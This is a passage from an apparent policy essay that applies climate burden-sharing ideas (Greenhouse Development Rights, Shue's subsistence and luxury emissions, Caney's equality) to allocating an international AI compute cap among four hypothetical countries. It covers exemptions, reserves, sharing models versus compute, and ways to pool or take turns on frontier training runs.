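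A compute version of the index also has no obvious way to exempt the poor. The climate version excludes "survival emissions" by assuming that emissions rise with personal income. But a few companies do nearly all frontier training, so no part of a 300-unit training run corresponds to the consumption of a household with an income of $5,000.

### Objections to the threshold and the weights

Baer and colleagues use income as a measure of development because, in poor and middle-income countries, it closely tracks infant mortality, life expectancy, nutrition and schooling, and because it directly indicates who can pay. They agree that it is crude, and some critics may consider it a poor measure because it ignores health, security and political freedom.

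The level of the threshold is harder to defend. In the 2007 edition, lowering it from $9,000 to $6,000 reduces the American RCI from 34.3 to 31.1 percent, raises China's from 7.0 to 9.0 percent, and more than doubles India's. Raising it to $12,000 has the opposite effect. The United States has the largest obligation in every version, but the choice matters a lot to countries where many people earn close to the threshold. Setting the threshold by a general rule before anyone calculates the national results would make it harder for governments to bargain over.

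Every dollar of income above the threshold counts equally toward a country's capacity, whether a billionaire or a shopkeeper earns it. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to higher incomes might better fit common ideas of fairness. This would shift more of the burden to rich countries and to countries with very rich elites.

Counting individual incomes also does not guarantee that the rich will pay. Unfairland owes money because of its wealthiest 20,000 people, but its government could raise the sum by taxing bread, which would leave the poor worse off because their compatriots are rich. Baer and colleagues admit that a treaty cannot dictate how governments divide the cost at home, and say only that charging the poor would violate the spirit of the scheme. An AI fund could refuse to finance projects in countries that charged the poor, although that might hurt the poor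 further.

In the climate version, the weights hardly matter for most countries. Increasing the weight of responsibility from 0.2 to 0.6 in the 2007 edition raises the American RCI only from 33.1 to 35.4 percent, because the United States has high shares of both capacity and responsibility. Russia is an exception because it emitted a lot for its income, and its RCI rises by half, from 1.9 to 2.9 percent.

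In the compute example, the weights matter far more because A has 80 percent of the responsibility but only 50 percent of the capacity. A's allowance would be 600 units if only responsibility counted, but 900 if only capacity counted, leaving C with 10. A loses share only if responsibility receives more than two-thirds of the weight.

The 2007 edition gave capacity more weight than responsibility because Baer and colleagues thought it fairer to place the burden on a rich country with low emissions than on a poor country with high emissions. If compute quotas used the same weighting, A would keep more compute and C would keep less.

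## Subsistence and luxury uses of compute

Greenhouse Development Rights exempt people whose income is below the development threshold, regardless of what they burn fuel for. The idea behind the exemption was originally about what emissions are used for. Henry Shue, the philosopher who proposed making some emission rights non-transferable, set it out in *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993). Applied to compute, Shue's idea would protect some training runs and queries because of what people need them for.

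### Shue's argument

Economists often advise cutting emissions wherever that costs least. Shue objected that the cheapest cuts may hurt poor people most. A family that cooks on a kerosene stove might accept less money to give up its fuel than a driver would to give up a sports car, but only because the family is so poor. Shue later wrote in *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition* (2019) that he devised the distinction between subsistence and luxury emissions because market schemes such as cap-and-trade could price the poorest people out of energy.

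Shue gives emissions that are essential for "survival or decency" near-absolute priority over all others. His reason, quoted in Hickey's *Having Too Much* (2023), is that it is unfair to make some people "surrender necessities so that other people can retain luxuries". In *After You* (1994), Shue added that even if the world only had to hold emissions constant, poor people would need to emit more to escape poverty, so the rich would have to cut by at least as much. Clean energy would end this conflict, but Shue doubted that politicians would pay for the switch.

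*Emissions Sufficientarianism* (Duus-Otterstrom, 2024) states the principle more exactly, saying that each person has a moral right to the emissions necessary to secure a sufficient standard of living. Emissions aren't necessary if the person could have reached that standard with less. Some philosophers set the standard at the basic needs of a healthy life of normal length, while others include a reasonable degree of comfort. Most also permit further emissions under another rule. Vanderheiden would divide these equally, and Caney would auction them. Duus-Otterstrom argues that only subsistence emissions are now permissible, because nobody knows how long future people will depend on fossil fuels, and today's luxury emissions could use up the emissions they need.

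Baer and colleagues turned Shue's priority into an exemption from costs for income and emissions below the threshold. They describe this as a fairly modest tax on the luxury consumption of the wealthy. They justify it mainly on political grounds, arguing that developing countries will not join a treaty that threatens their development. Using income made the priority easy to calculate but less precise, because the threshold ignores what emissions are used for. The exemption covers a poor man's joyride on a motorbike, for example, but not a rich woman's hospital heating once her total emissions pass the threshold.

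A right to emit does not imply an exemption from costs. In an example by the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker in a blizzard may break into an empty cabin to survive, but should pay for the damage afterwards. Similarly, a country's hospital could have a right to run a diagnostic model while the country paid its full share of a treaty's costs.

### Need, importance and danger

A use of compute is a subsistence use if someone would fall below a minimally decent standard of living without it and no reasonable alternative would meet the need with less compute. Every other use is a luxury use, following the convention Corvino describes for emissions. Luxury uses therefore include many that people wouldn't ordinarily call luxurious, such as most university research.

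The condition about alternatives excludes many uses. *Sustainable AI Assistance Through Digital Sobriety* (2026) classifies a query as unnecessary if a non-AI tool, such as a web search, would help about as much and consume less. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking whether a task needs AI at all, then choosing the smallest model that can do it with a margin of safety. A clinic that could detect anaemia with a cheap blood test would have no subsistence claim to a large model, even if the diagnosis were important.

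Need is also different from importance and danger. An application is essential if it serves an important purpose, even when nobody's basic needs depend on it, and dangerous if it could contribute to a catastrophe, whatever its purpose.

| Use | Subsistence? | Essential? | Danger of catastrophe | Type of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis in a rural clinic | Yes, if nothing simpler works | Yes | Very low | Inference |
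| Model for a language with few speakers | Depends on the standard | Yes | Very low | Small training run |
| Flood forecasting | Yes, if other forecasts are inadequate | Yes | Very low | Small training run, inference |
| National defence | Disputed | Yes | Possibly high | Both |
| Targeting advertisements | No | No | Low | Mostly inference |
| Generating entertainment | No | Rarely | Low | Mostly inference |
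| Frontier run said to speed up medicine | Unproven | Yes | Possibly high | Frontier training run |

The clinic and the flood forecasters have the strongest claims to compute, and they need little of it. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) estimates that a model with half a trillion parameters uses about 8×10^14 FLOP to answer a typical query. A clinic with 100 queries a day would therefore use about 3×10^19 FLOP a year. The compute used to train Grok 4 could supply about 17 million such clinics for a year.

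Training a model for a small language also takes little compute. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, or piece of a word. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text, more than most small languages have, would take 1.2×10^20 FLOP. That is about a hundredth of the amount at which the MIRI draft treaty begins to require approval. Whether the model is a subsistence use depends on how subsistence is defined. It could count if subsistence means a decent life, since that could include using one's own language, but under a standard of basic needs it might count only if speakers relied on it for something like medical advice.

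Defence is harder to classify because physical security is as basic a need as food, but one country's military AI can make its neighbours less secure. If country A claimed an exemption for 300 units of compute, country B would want one too, and both might end up with more compute and no more security. Bornstein and Bedi say White House policy reflects the view that national security requires unimpeded AI development. An exemption broad enough to satisfy that view would leave no cap.

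Advertising looks like the clearest luxury use. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026) argues that much of the apparent need for frontier-scale compute comes from business models built on advertising and surveillance, not from the tasks users want done. However, advertising also pays for free services that poor people use, and a video-maker in D may live on her income from generated cartoons. Shue discusses a similar problem with consumer goods whose only merit is that making them creates jobs. He thinks rich countries should create better jobs instead of protecting these goods, but this would do little for the video-maker until those jobs exist.

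The medical frontier run is the hardest case. Duus-Otterstrom's principle allows one person to emit on another's behalf, so a developer in A could claim to be acting for patients in D. It would have to show that a smaller, specialised model would not be enough and that the treatments would reach those patients, which nobody could show before the run. Afterwards the developer could sell the same model to advertisers, and a model that helps chemists design drugs might also help someone design a pathogen. *The limit of climate justice* argues that philosophers must consider the harm done by subsistence emissions and abandon Shue's version of the limit, because so little of the carbon budget is left. That argument is much stronger against a 300-unit run than against a clinic.

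### Proposals to limit some uses and exempt others

Bornstein and Bedi would cap inference but exempt training, because they think that limiting training as well would be unrealistic and would hold back leading research. They want to save energy and help smaller companies compete, and they consider a cap on inference sufficient, partly because inference brings in much of the revenue and causes a large part of AI's emissions. A cap meant to prevent catastrophe should do the reverse, because theirs would leave frontier training runs unlimited and restrict services that clinics depend on.

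Bornstein and Bedi's scheme also counts all inference the same, whether it targets an advertisement or interprets an X-ray. A company's allowance is based on its existing computation, multiplied by an efficiency benchmark and an adjustment factor. A company short of allowances would probably serve whoever paid most, which is the outcome Shue feared for energy. Regulators could raise the adjustment factor for companies that serve clinics, though Bornstein and Bedi don't suggest this.

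In *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) consider restricting reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem, to applications that demonstrably improve human wellbeing. Cancer research, renewable energy and climate modelling would qualify, while holiday planning, personalised advertising and entertainment would face restrictions. Developers might have to justify a use against the UN's Sustainable Development Goals or a similar standard.

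A test of importance suits the aim of limiting energy use, but it would be a poor safety rule, because it would restrict holiday planning, which endangers almost nobody, and allow advanced medical research, some of which could be dangerous. It would not protect subsistence either, since cancer research in a rich country would pass as easily as a clinic in a poor one.

*Plateau That Never Comes* (Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) suggests a milder rule that would apply only when computing power, electricity or water is scarce. Data centres could then prioritize public-interest, scientific and accessibility work over speculative or "engagement-maximizing" uses. A priority list is easier to defend than a ban because misclassifying a use delays the work instead of prohibiting it.

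### Whether anyone needs compute

People need health, safety and an income, and compute is at most a means to these. A village without a doctor might gain more from a nurse and a refrigerator for vaccines than from any model. Emissions are also only a means, and now that clean energy can be as affordable as fossil fuel, Shue applies his distinction between subsistence and luxury to energy instead of emissions. Treating compute the same way would give people a claim to health care, and to compute only where it was the most practical way to provide that care.

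This weakens claims to training compute in particular, since access to a model from abroad could often meet the need. The clinic's claim to inference compute remains largely intact, because a patient who lives a day's journey from the nearest radiologist still needs help, even if her country should have trained more radiologists.

### Telling one use from another

An hour of computing on a given chip can serve a hospital or an advertiser. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds compute easier to account for than data or researchers, but the amount a country has used reveals little about what it was used for.

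The Montreal Protocol, the environmental treaty that phased out CFCs and similar chemicals, does exempt some uses. Its parties agreed on a test in 1992, in UNEP's *Decision IV/25*. A use is "essential" only if it is necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society, and has no feasible and acceptable substitute. Governments nominate uses, a technical panel assesses the quantity and duration, and the parties decide. Users must take all economically feasible steps to minimise the amount they use, and the panel reports when a use should no longer qualify.

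Much of this procedure would suit inference, because a provider usually knows whether its customer is a hospital. The duty to minimise would also be useful, since exempt users otherwise have no reason to economise. The procedure suits training less well. Inspectors can tell an asthma inhaler from a can of hairspray, but a general-purpose model has no single use, and the developer can change its plans after the training run. Exempting part of a country's compute also frees the rest for other uses. If B received 20 extra units for medical models that it would have trained anyway, it could use 20 of its ordinary units for advertising.

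The larger difficulty is that a frontier cap hardly affects basic uses. Even a per-run ceiling as low as 10^24 FLOP would permit the language model and the flood models, and it would not apply to the clinic's queries. An exemption would therefore protect little except the medical frontier run, which has the weakest claim and the greatest potential for harm. The exemption would matter more under a cap on inference, or under a chip limit that made chips too expensive for hospitals in D.

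### A reserved minimum

Governments could avoid judging individual uses by reserving a small amount of compute for each country before dividing the rest. Suppose the four countries have a cap of 1,000 units and reserve 0.1 unit per million people. A receives 5 units, B 20, C 50 and D 25. They then divide the remaining 900 units using one of the ordinary rules.

| Rule for the rest | Reserve | A | B | C | D |
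|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current use | None | 700 | 200 | 80 | 20 |
| Current use | 100 units | 635 | 200 | 122 | 43 |
| Greenhouse Development Rights | None | 750 | 153 | 70 | 27 |
| Greenhouse Development Rights | 100 units | 690 | 149 | 111 | 50 |
| Population | None | 50 | 200 | 500 | 250 |
| Population | 100 units | 50 | 200 | 500 | 250 |

If the remaining 900 units are divided in proportion to current use, the reserve more than doubles D's allowance and raises C's by half. A loses 65 units but can still make two frontier runs a year. If the 900 units are divided by population, as Vanderheiden would do for emissions, the reserve doesn't change the totals. If governments auctioned the 900 units, as Caney would, A would probably buy most of them, and D would have its 25 units and perhaps a share of the revenue.

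The reserve is much larger than basic training needs. If a 300-unit run corresponds to Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP, D's 25 units would be enough to train about 350,000 small language models of the size estimated earlier. A thousandth of the reserve would cover 350 a year. At 0.1 unit per million people, the scheme is a modest equal share for every country, and its supporters would have to defend it as one.

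A size limit would be a simpler way to protect basic training. The treaty could exempt every run below 10^22 FLOP from the budget, whatever its purpose. Advertisers would also benefit, but a run of that size adds little danger. Inspectors would need to check that nobody was splitting a large run into many small ones.

A reserve helps C and D more when the cap is tight. With a cap of 500 units, Greenhouse Development Rights would leave C with 25 units and D with 20. The same reserve would raise these to 66 and 44. If governments cut the cap to 100 units, the reserve would take up the entire budget and no country could make a frontier run. That would resemble Duus-Otterstrom's rule for emissions, under which nothing beyond the minimum is permissible.

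## Sharing compute or sharing what it produces

The schemes so far would give countries compute for training models. Most people in D have no direct use for training compute. They may want medical advice or a translation, and a model that a company trained in A could provide both. A treaty could therefore leave training where it is and share the results.

### The argument from copying

The case for sharing results has four premises:

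1. Once a developer has trained a model, anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost.
2. One person's use of the model leaves just as much of it for everyone else.
3. People value training compute for the use of the models it produces.
4. A second run that produces a similar model adds little for people who can already use the first model.

If all this is true, one training run can serve every country, so there is no point in giving each country an equal share of training compute. Doing so may also be wasteful, because it can split a budget into parts too small to produce a good model.

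Economists call a good non-rival if one person can use it without leaving less of it for others. A recipe is non-rival, and so is a trained model. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, describes Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Kimi website as a "3T-class" model, which means it has roughly three trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model would fit on an ordinary hard drive.

In the four-country example, equal shares per person allow one frontier run a year, in country C. A, B and D have 500 units between them, but none has the 300 that a run takes. If the cap of 1,000 units were not split, it would cover three frontier runs, and people in all four countries could use all three models. Governments that wanted a stricter limit could allow only one shared run and leave the other 700 units unused.

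Emissions differ because the benefits of burning fuel go mostly to the emitter or to paying customers. A family's boiler heats only that family's home, though some benefits spread further, as when a steelworks sells its steel abroad. To give more people these benefits, governments have to let more people burn fuel or find them another source of energy.

Supporters and critics of compute shares agree that models are easy to copy. A second training run can still add substantial value, because competition between developers keeps prices down and separately trained models make different mistakes. Supporters mainly object to the idea that people value training compute only because they can use the resulting models. A country may also want the income, skills and control that come with training.

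### The cost of running a model

The model is non-rival, but the chips and electricity that run it are not. Chip time and electricity used for a patient in C are not available to a patient in D. If each of the 1,000 million people in the example asked ten questions a day, answering them would take about 2.9×10^27 FLOP a year, based on Bornstein and Bedi's estimate of 8×10^14 FLOP per query. That is nearly six times the training compute of Grok 4.

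In *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025), dig.watch's record of a panel discussion, OpenAI's Ivy Lau-Schindewolf says the problem goes beyond unequal access, because "everyone needs more" compute. The moderator, Fabro Steibel of a Brazilian research institute, says Brazil has 0.2 percent of the world's computing power. He thinks Brazil needs access to compute but not necessarily its own supply. He proposes an alliance modelled on Gavi, which pools money from governments and foundations to buy vaccines. This is a good parallel because any number of factories can use the same vaccine formula, but each dose protects only one person.

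A free model can therefore still be expensive to use. Anyone may download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens to run it for customers (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A hospital that wanted to run its own copy at one byte per parameter would need the memory of nearly 40 H100s. The MIRI draft treaty would require a cluster of that size to be in a monitored facility, even if the hospital never trained anything.

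Sharing models would thus reduce the importance of training shares but increase the importance of who has the chips for inference.

### Caney's objection to separate shares

Caney's view that equality concerns people's lives as a whole is especially relevant when one good can substitute for another. In Caney's example, one person may emit a tonne of greenhouse gases and another only three-quarters of a tonne, but the second has more efficient equipment and so gets just as much energy. It would be odd to call this unfair. By the same reasoning, D has no complaint about lacking training compute if its people can use A's models as freely as people in A do.

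Caney would begin with a general account of what justice requires, such as food and health care for everyone, and check that the natural world can support it. Negotiators would then work out which emissions these entitlements require and look for substitutes, such as solar power. Several combinations would usually remain, and a political process would choose among them. If negotiators applied this method to D's need for health care, they might never reach the question of training compute.

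However, Caney accepts that some substitutes are imperfect, such as energy from an unpredictable supplier. In his view, a country that depends on such a supplier should receive something extra, perhaps money or more permits, until it considers the substitute as good as the original. Access to A's models would likewise be worth less to D if A might withdraw it.

*Global egalitarianism and climate change* defends equal emission shares against Caney's approach, partly by arguing that a rule for a single good can express a deeper moral view. Equal training shares might express the view that no country should dominate the others through AI, but rather weakly if D lacked the chips and engineers to use its share.

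If equal compute is not the aim, governments have to decide what should be equal instead:

| What governments equalise | What D might receive | What could remain unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 250 units a year | Chips, skills and the quality of models |
| Access to models | Use of the best model and enough chips to run it | Profits and control |
| Income from AI | A quarter of the profits that countries share | Access and control |
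| Control over AI | An equal say over what developers train and who may use it | Profits and skills |

There is little reason to equalise income from AI separately from other income, because money is worth the same wherever it comes from. The sums transferred could also be small. If A's developers earned $200 billion a year and a treaty shared a tenth of that among countries in proportion to population, D would receive $5 billion, or $20 per person.

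For access, having enough probably matters more than having as much as everyone else. A clinic needs a model that diagnoses reliably, not necessarily the newest one. Control is the hardest to replace with something else, because it resembles voting power, which Caney would keep equal.

### Options for sharing the benefits

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, surveys three options. Governments and companies could share the resources for developing AI, access to finished models, or the money that AI earns.

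AI resources include compute, data, training methods and skilled people. These depend on one another, so a country with chips but no engineers would gain little. Several countries could pool compute, as European states pool physics equipment at CERN, or a donor could pay for cloud computing time. Dennis and colleagues ask whether AI resources should be allocated per head, but leave the question open.

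Wider access could come from subsidies, cheaper ways of running models or lower prices in poor countries. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, so even a free subscription would not reach them.

The money could come from taxes or from the companies themselves. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, developers would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. OpenAI once had a similar idea, a cap on its investors' returns, but later dropped it. Foreign aid is also a discouraging precedent, since only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023.

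Dennis and colleagues also identify three motives for sharing, and these favour different options. People who want economic growth in poor countries may be content with cash or cheap access. People who want technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs, have more reason to ask for chips and training. Governments with geopolitical motives may offer benefits to countries that join a safety agreement or side with them against a rival. Governments offering such deals have reason to prefer access they can withdraw, which is what supporters of self-determination fear.

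Benefit sharing might be unnecessary if markets spread AI quickly anyway, or unworkable if companies and governments refuse to pay for it. It could also make dangerous capabilities more widely available.

### How far models already spread

Some developers already publish open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

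Moonshot reports that the model solved 65.7 percent of the tasks in a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An independent index that Willison cites also ranked it second to Opus 5.5 in October, but it did not keep that position. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to match scores that closed models have already achieved. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

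Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have lagged by four months on average since January 2026, about the capability gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. But *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions, and only four to six on public ones. Since developers can tune their models to public tests, the shorter estimates may somewhat understate the lag.

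A few months' delay would hardly matter to a clinic but could matter a lot to a software company or an army. The newsletter Interconnects observes that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up.

Knowledge of how to build the models spreads less well. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the full recipe for its training data. Other developers can use and modify these models but cannot reproduce them from scratch.

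Distillation also spreads capabilities. A developer in D could use it to get much of the ability of A's best model with a fraction of the original compute. American developers' terms of service generally forbid customers to build competing models through distillation, and in January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done so. Developers who object see distillation as taking the results of research they paid for. Its defenders can reply that it is a standard technique, and that the American companies trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission. A treaty that relied on shared models would have to settle this dispute, because a ban on distillation would remove one of the cheapest ways for D to get its own model.

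A compute cap might also end the current pattern. Companies publish weights partly to win users from competitors. If a cap left only A with enough compute for frontier runs, A's developers would have fewer competitors and less reason to publish. A treaty could allow training only if developers publish the weights, although governments might refuse this for the most dangerous models.

### What access leaves out

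The most obvious weakness of access is that the supplier can end it. In January 2025, people in seven UN member states, including China, Iran and Venezuela, could not officially use ChatGPT. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country could come to rely on foreign AI for its public services and then face a threat to cut it off unless it adopted certain policies. If the supplier broke its promise of access, the country could be worse off than if it had never received help, because without that help it might have built an alternative.

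Downloaded weights protect a country much better, since the developer cannot take them back, but they become outdated and are of little use without somewhere to run them. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) reports that attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. This is an argument for having inference chips at home or in several friendly countries, but it has little bearing on where developers train the models.

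Models also reflect their makers' choices. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data before it released K3.1 Pro's weights. That was probably a sensible precaution, but it limits everyone who downloads the model, including people who would have used those skills to defend a hospital's network. Other choices can't be justified as precautions. For example, Dennis and colleagues note that most leading models work best for English speakers.

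Users can change an open model a good deal by training it further on their own data. Stauffacher thinks adapting open models to local languages, laws, farming and health care provides most of the benefit for development at a fraction of the cost of building new ones. If so, the problem of model makers' choices justifies a small compute allowance for adaptation, but not an equal share of frontier training.

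Profits and skills are harder to share. Governments can transfer profits if they are willing, but engineers learn to train large models by training them, and the best engineers move to where the compute is. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there as of 2022. But an equal share of compute would not keep engineers in D if A's companies paid them ten times as much.

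Finally, dependence may be a loss even if the supplier never abuses it. A tenant with a kind landlord, unlike an owner, still has to consider what the landlord might do. This is the best argument for wanting more than access, but compute shares would provide only limited independence. D would still buy its chips from abroad, and its 250 units would not be enough for a frontier run.

### Free access without the right to train

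Suppose A offers D free, permanent use of its best model, including every new version and the computing power to run it. In return, D gives up its 250 units and the right to train its own models.

If people value training compute only for the models it produces, D should accept. D would need years to build the data centres and power stations to use its allowance, whereas the offer would help its patients immediately. D also need not worry about withdrawal if it trusts A's promise that the offer is permanent. It would still be wise to ask for a copy of the weights and for chips on its own territory, in case A changed its mind.

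A could meet several of the other objections by improving the offer. It could share its profits, train engineers from D, and let D keep 25 units for adaptation, the same amount as in the reserve described earlier. If a frontier run takes as much compute as Grok 4 did, 25 units are about 4×10^25 FLOP. Adaptation can achieve a lot with that much compute, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of an earlier model, Kimi K3.

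To test whether even the improved offer is a full substitute, we can reverse it. If C offered A the same terms, A would almost certainly refuse to close its laboratories, partly because A has a large industry to lose and D does not. But A would probably refuse even if C replaced all its lost profit, because A's government would not want C to decide which models its hospitals and armed forces could use. D has the same reason to hesitate, though it may be too poor to refuse.

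That reason concerns control, and 250 units would not give D much control. D would gain more from a vote on what A trains and on the terms of access. If all four countries gave up national training for a jointly controlled model, D would still have no right to train alone, but it would no longer be subordinate to A.

D's government might therefore sensibly accept A's offer for a fixed term, perhaps ten years, with the weights stored in D's own data centres. It should not permanently give up the right to train, because nobody can predict what that right will be worth once D has the chips and engineers to use it.

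## Training runs too large for one country's share

D's 250 units fall 50 short of the 300 needed for a frontier run. A similar shortfall in emissions would matter much less, because a town allowed to emit 250 tonnes of carbon dioxide instead of 300 can still heat five-sixths as many homes. Training compute is harder to divide because its value depends on how much of it goes into a single model, so three models trained with 100 units each don't substitute for one trained with 300.

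### How much smaller runs can do

A developer with 100 units can still plan a smaller run and get a complete model, which is sometimes only a little weaker. According to Stanford HAI, the open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several tests with about one-ninetieth of the parameters. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

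However, small final runs can depend on large research budgets. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that OpenAI probably used more compute, including experiments, to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. In the four-country example, if each frontier model needed 300 units of experiments as well as its final run, and the cap counted both, 1,000 units would be enough for only one model, and no country could build it alone.

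What counts as a frontier run also changes quickly. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one site could already complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size a month. If efficiency triples each year, D's 250 units will be able to do what 300 units do now in about two months. B's 200 units will reach that point in four to five months, and A's 50 in about 20 months. By then C could do more with 300 units than it can today. A country with a small share can therefore still build a good model, but it can't keep up with the leader.

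### The cost of a frontier run

Developers have probably exceeded Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP by now. OpenAI's president says GPT-6 Astra was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 chips, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. In the forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov estimates 1.3×10^27 FLOP for a frontier run in 2026 and 2×10^28 in 2028. His estimates rest on hardware plans and many assumptions.

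Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, project the costs in billions of dollars:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

The cost of a run includes electricity and a share of the hardware, but not salaries. The projection is based on this cost growing 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a rate of 3.5-fold, at which a leading run in 2028 would cost about $21 billion. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, finds only a tenfold rise between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or about a doubling each year. Poleg's figure may be too low because companies disclose so little about their latest models.

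Many rich countries could afford a single run at these prices. Staying at the frontier costs far more, because a developer needs new models, experiments and a larger cluster every year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. It plans to spend much more, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

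Only the United States and China clearly have enough chips for such runs now. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's data centre in Horinger at 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. The Horinger site has about 105,000 H100-equivalents, enough to repeat the Grok 4 run in about ten weeks at 40 percent of peak speed. Abecassis and colleagues count only 79,000 H100-equivalents in the other six G7 countries combined as of October 2025. If those countries linked all these chips, they could repeat the Grok 4 run in three months, but a run of 1.3×10^27 FLOP would take almost eight. The count covers known clusters, and countries have built more since.

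Other countries have trained smaller models. Epoch AI's list of runs above 10^25 FLOP includes one by the Saudi oil company Aramco that used about 1/45 of Grok 4's compute. Abecassis and colleagues argue that no mid-sized economy could sustain a frontier programme alone without something like a wartime economy. That claim may be too strong, since $50 billion is about 2 percent of Italy's national income. But Italy would also have to obtain the chips and recruit the researchers.

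### Dividing three runs among four countries

Under equal per-capita shares, only C can make a frontier run alone, although the cap has room for three. A and D can make a second run by pooling their shares, which total exactly the 300 units needed. The third run is possible only if B combines its 200 units with the 200 that C has left, which leaves 100 unused.

B, C and D could make all three runs without A, because they have 950 units between them. A's allowance therefore gives it little bargaining power, although its chips and engineers give it a great deal.

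Apart from selling units to one another, the countries could use any of these arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who holds the model | What a departing member takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling with joint ownership | The partners, by contract | Each partner, or a trustee | Its unspent units and perhaps a copy |
| Taking turns | The country whose turn it is | The same country | Its own models and future units |
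| Lottery | The winner | The winner | Its own models and future units |
| Saving | Each country | Each country | Its own models; saved units may lapse |
| One common project | All members, by vote | The project | Money or a licence, if the agreement provides for it |

### Pooling, taking turns and drawing lots

Pooling suits A and D because A is short of units and D is short of hardware. Suppose A contributes 50 units and most of the hardware, while D contributes 250 units. If ownership depended only on units, A would own a sixth of the model, and it would probably ask for more. Either country could also halt the run by leaving, since there are no units to spare. The contract should therefore commit both countries' units before training begins.

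Partners have made such contracts for less valuable models. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes OpenGPT-X, in which ten German organisations divided the work into defined packages. Partnership agreements usually define who has authority in such projects. A finished model is also easier to share than a factory, because each partner can keep a copy. But any partner can then misuse its copy or fail to protect it from theft.

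Taking turns avoids joint decisions. If A and D made one run a year between them, A's contribution would entitle it to one run in six. The order matters because either country could leave after its turn. If A went first, it would use 250 of D's units and could leave without returning any. If A went last, D would have used 250 of A's units before A's turn. Giving A the third or fourth turn would limit the most either country could owe the other to 150 units.

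Turns also differ in value. Countries that go early get a lead, while later ones have better algorithms but spend years without a model of their own. Taking turns is therefore a reasonable way to share research runs, but a poor way to share models that governments consider essential to their security.

A lottery would give A a one-in-six chance each year and D a five-in-six chance. It is quick, and nobody can accuse the organisers of favouring a country if the draw is honest. Drawing lots seems fairest when people have similar claims to something they cannot split. However, there would be too few frontier runs for luck to even out reliably. A would have a 16 percent chance of winning nothing in ten years, and a government that kept losing would have little reason to stay.

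### Saving units for a later run

D could make a frontier run without a partner by saving its 250 units for a year. It would then have 500 units, enough for one run with 200 left over. Over six years, saving would allow one frontier run by A, four by B, ten by C and five by D. Each country would decide for itself and own what it trained.

Saving makes the annual cap less reliable. If every country saved its whole allowance in the first year, they could together use 2,000 units in the second. Saved units also buy more capability as algorithms improve. Suppose efficiency triples in a year and governments cut the cap to a third to compensate. D's new allowance is 83 units, and a run with the capability of today's frontier now takes 100. If D's 250 saved units kept their full value, it could make three such runs. The treaty would have to reduce saved units at the same rate as new ones, which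 would leave D enough for one run.

D would also need enough chips to use 300 units in one year, and would have to find other uses for them in years when it was saving units.

A run that continued past the end of the year would avoid some of these problems. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. In a nine-month run, D could use 250 units before the new year and 50 after it, and B could use 200 and 100. A would need six years of allowances, so it would have to save them up or find a partner.

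### One common project

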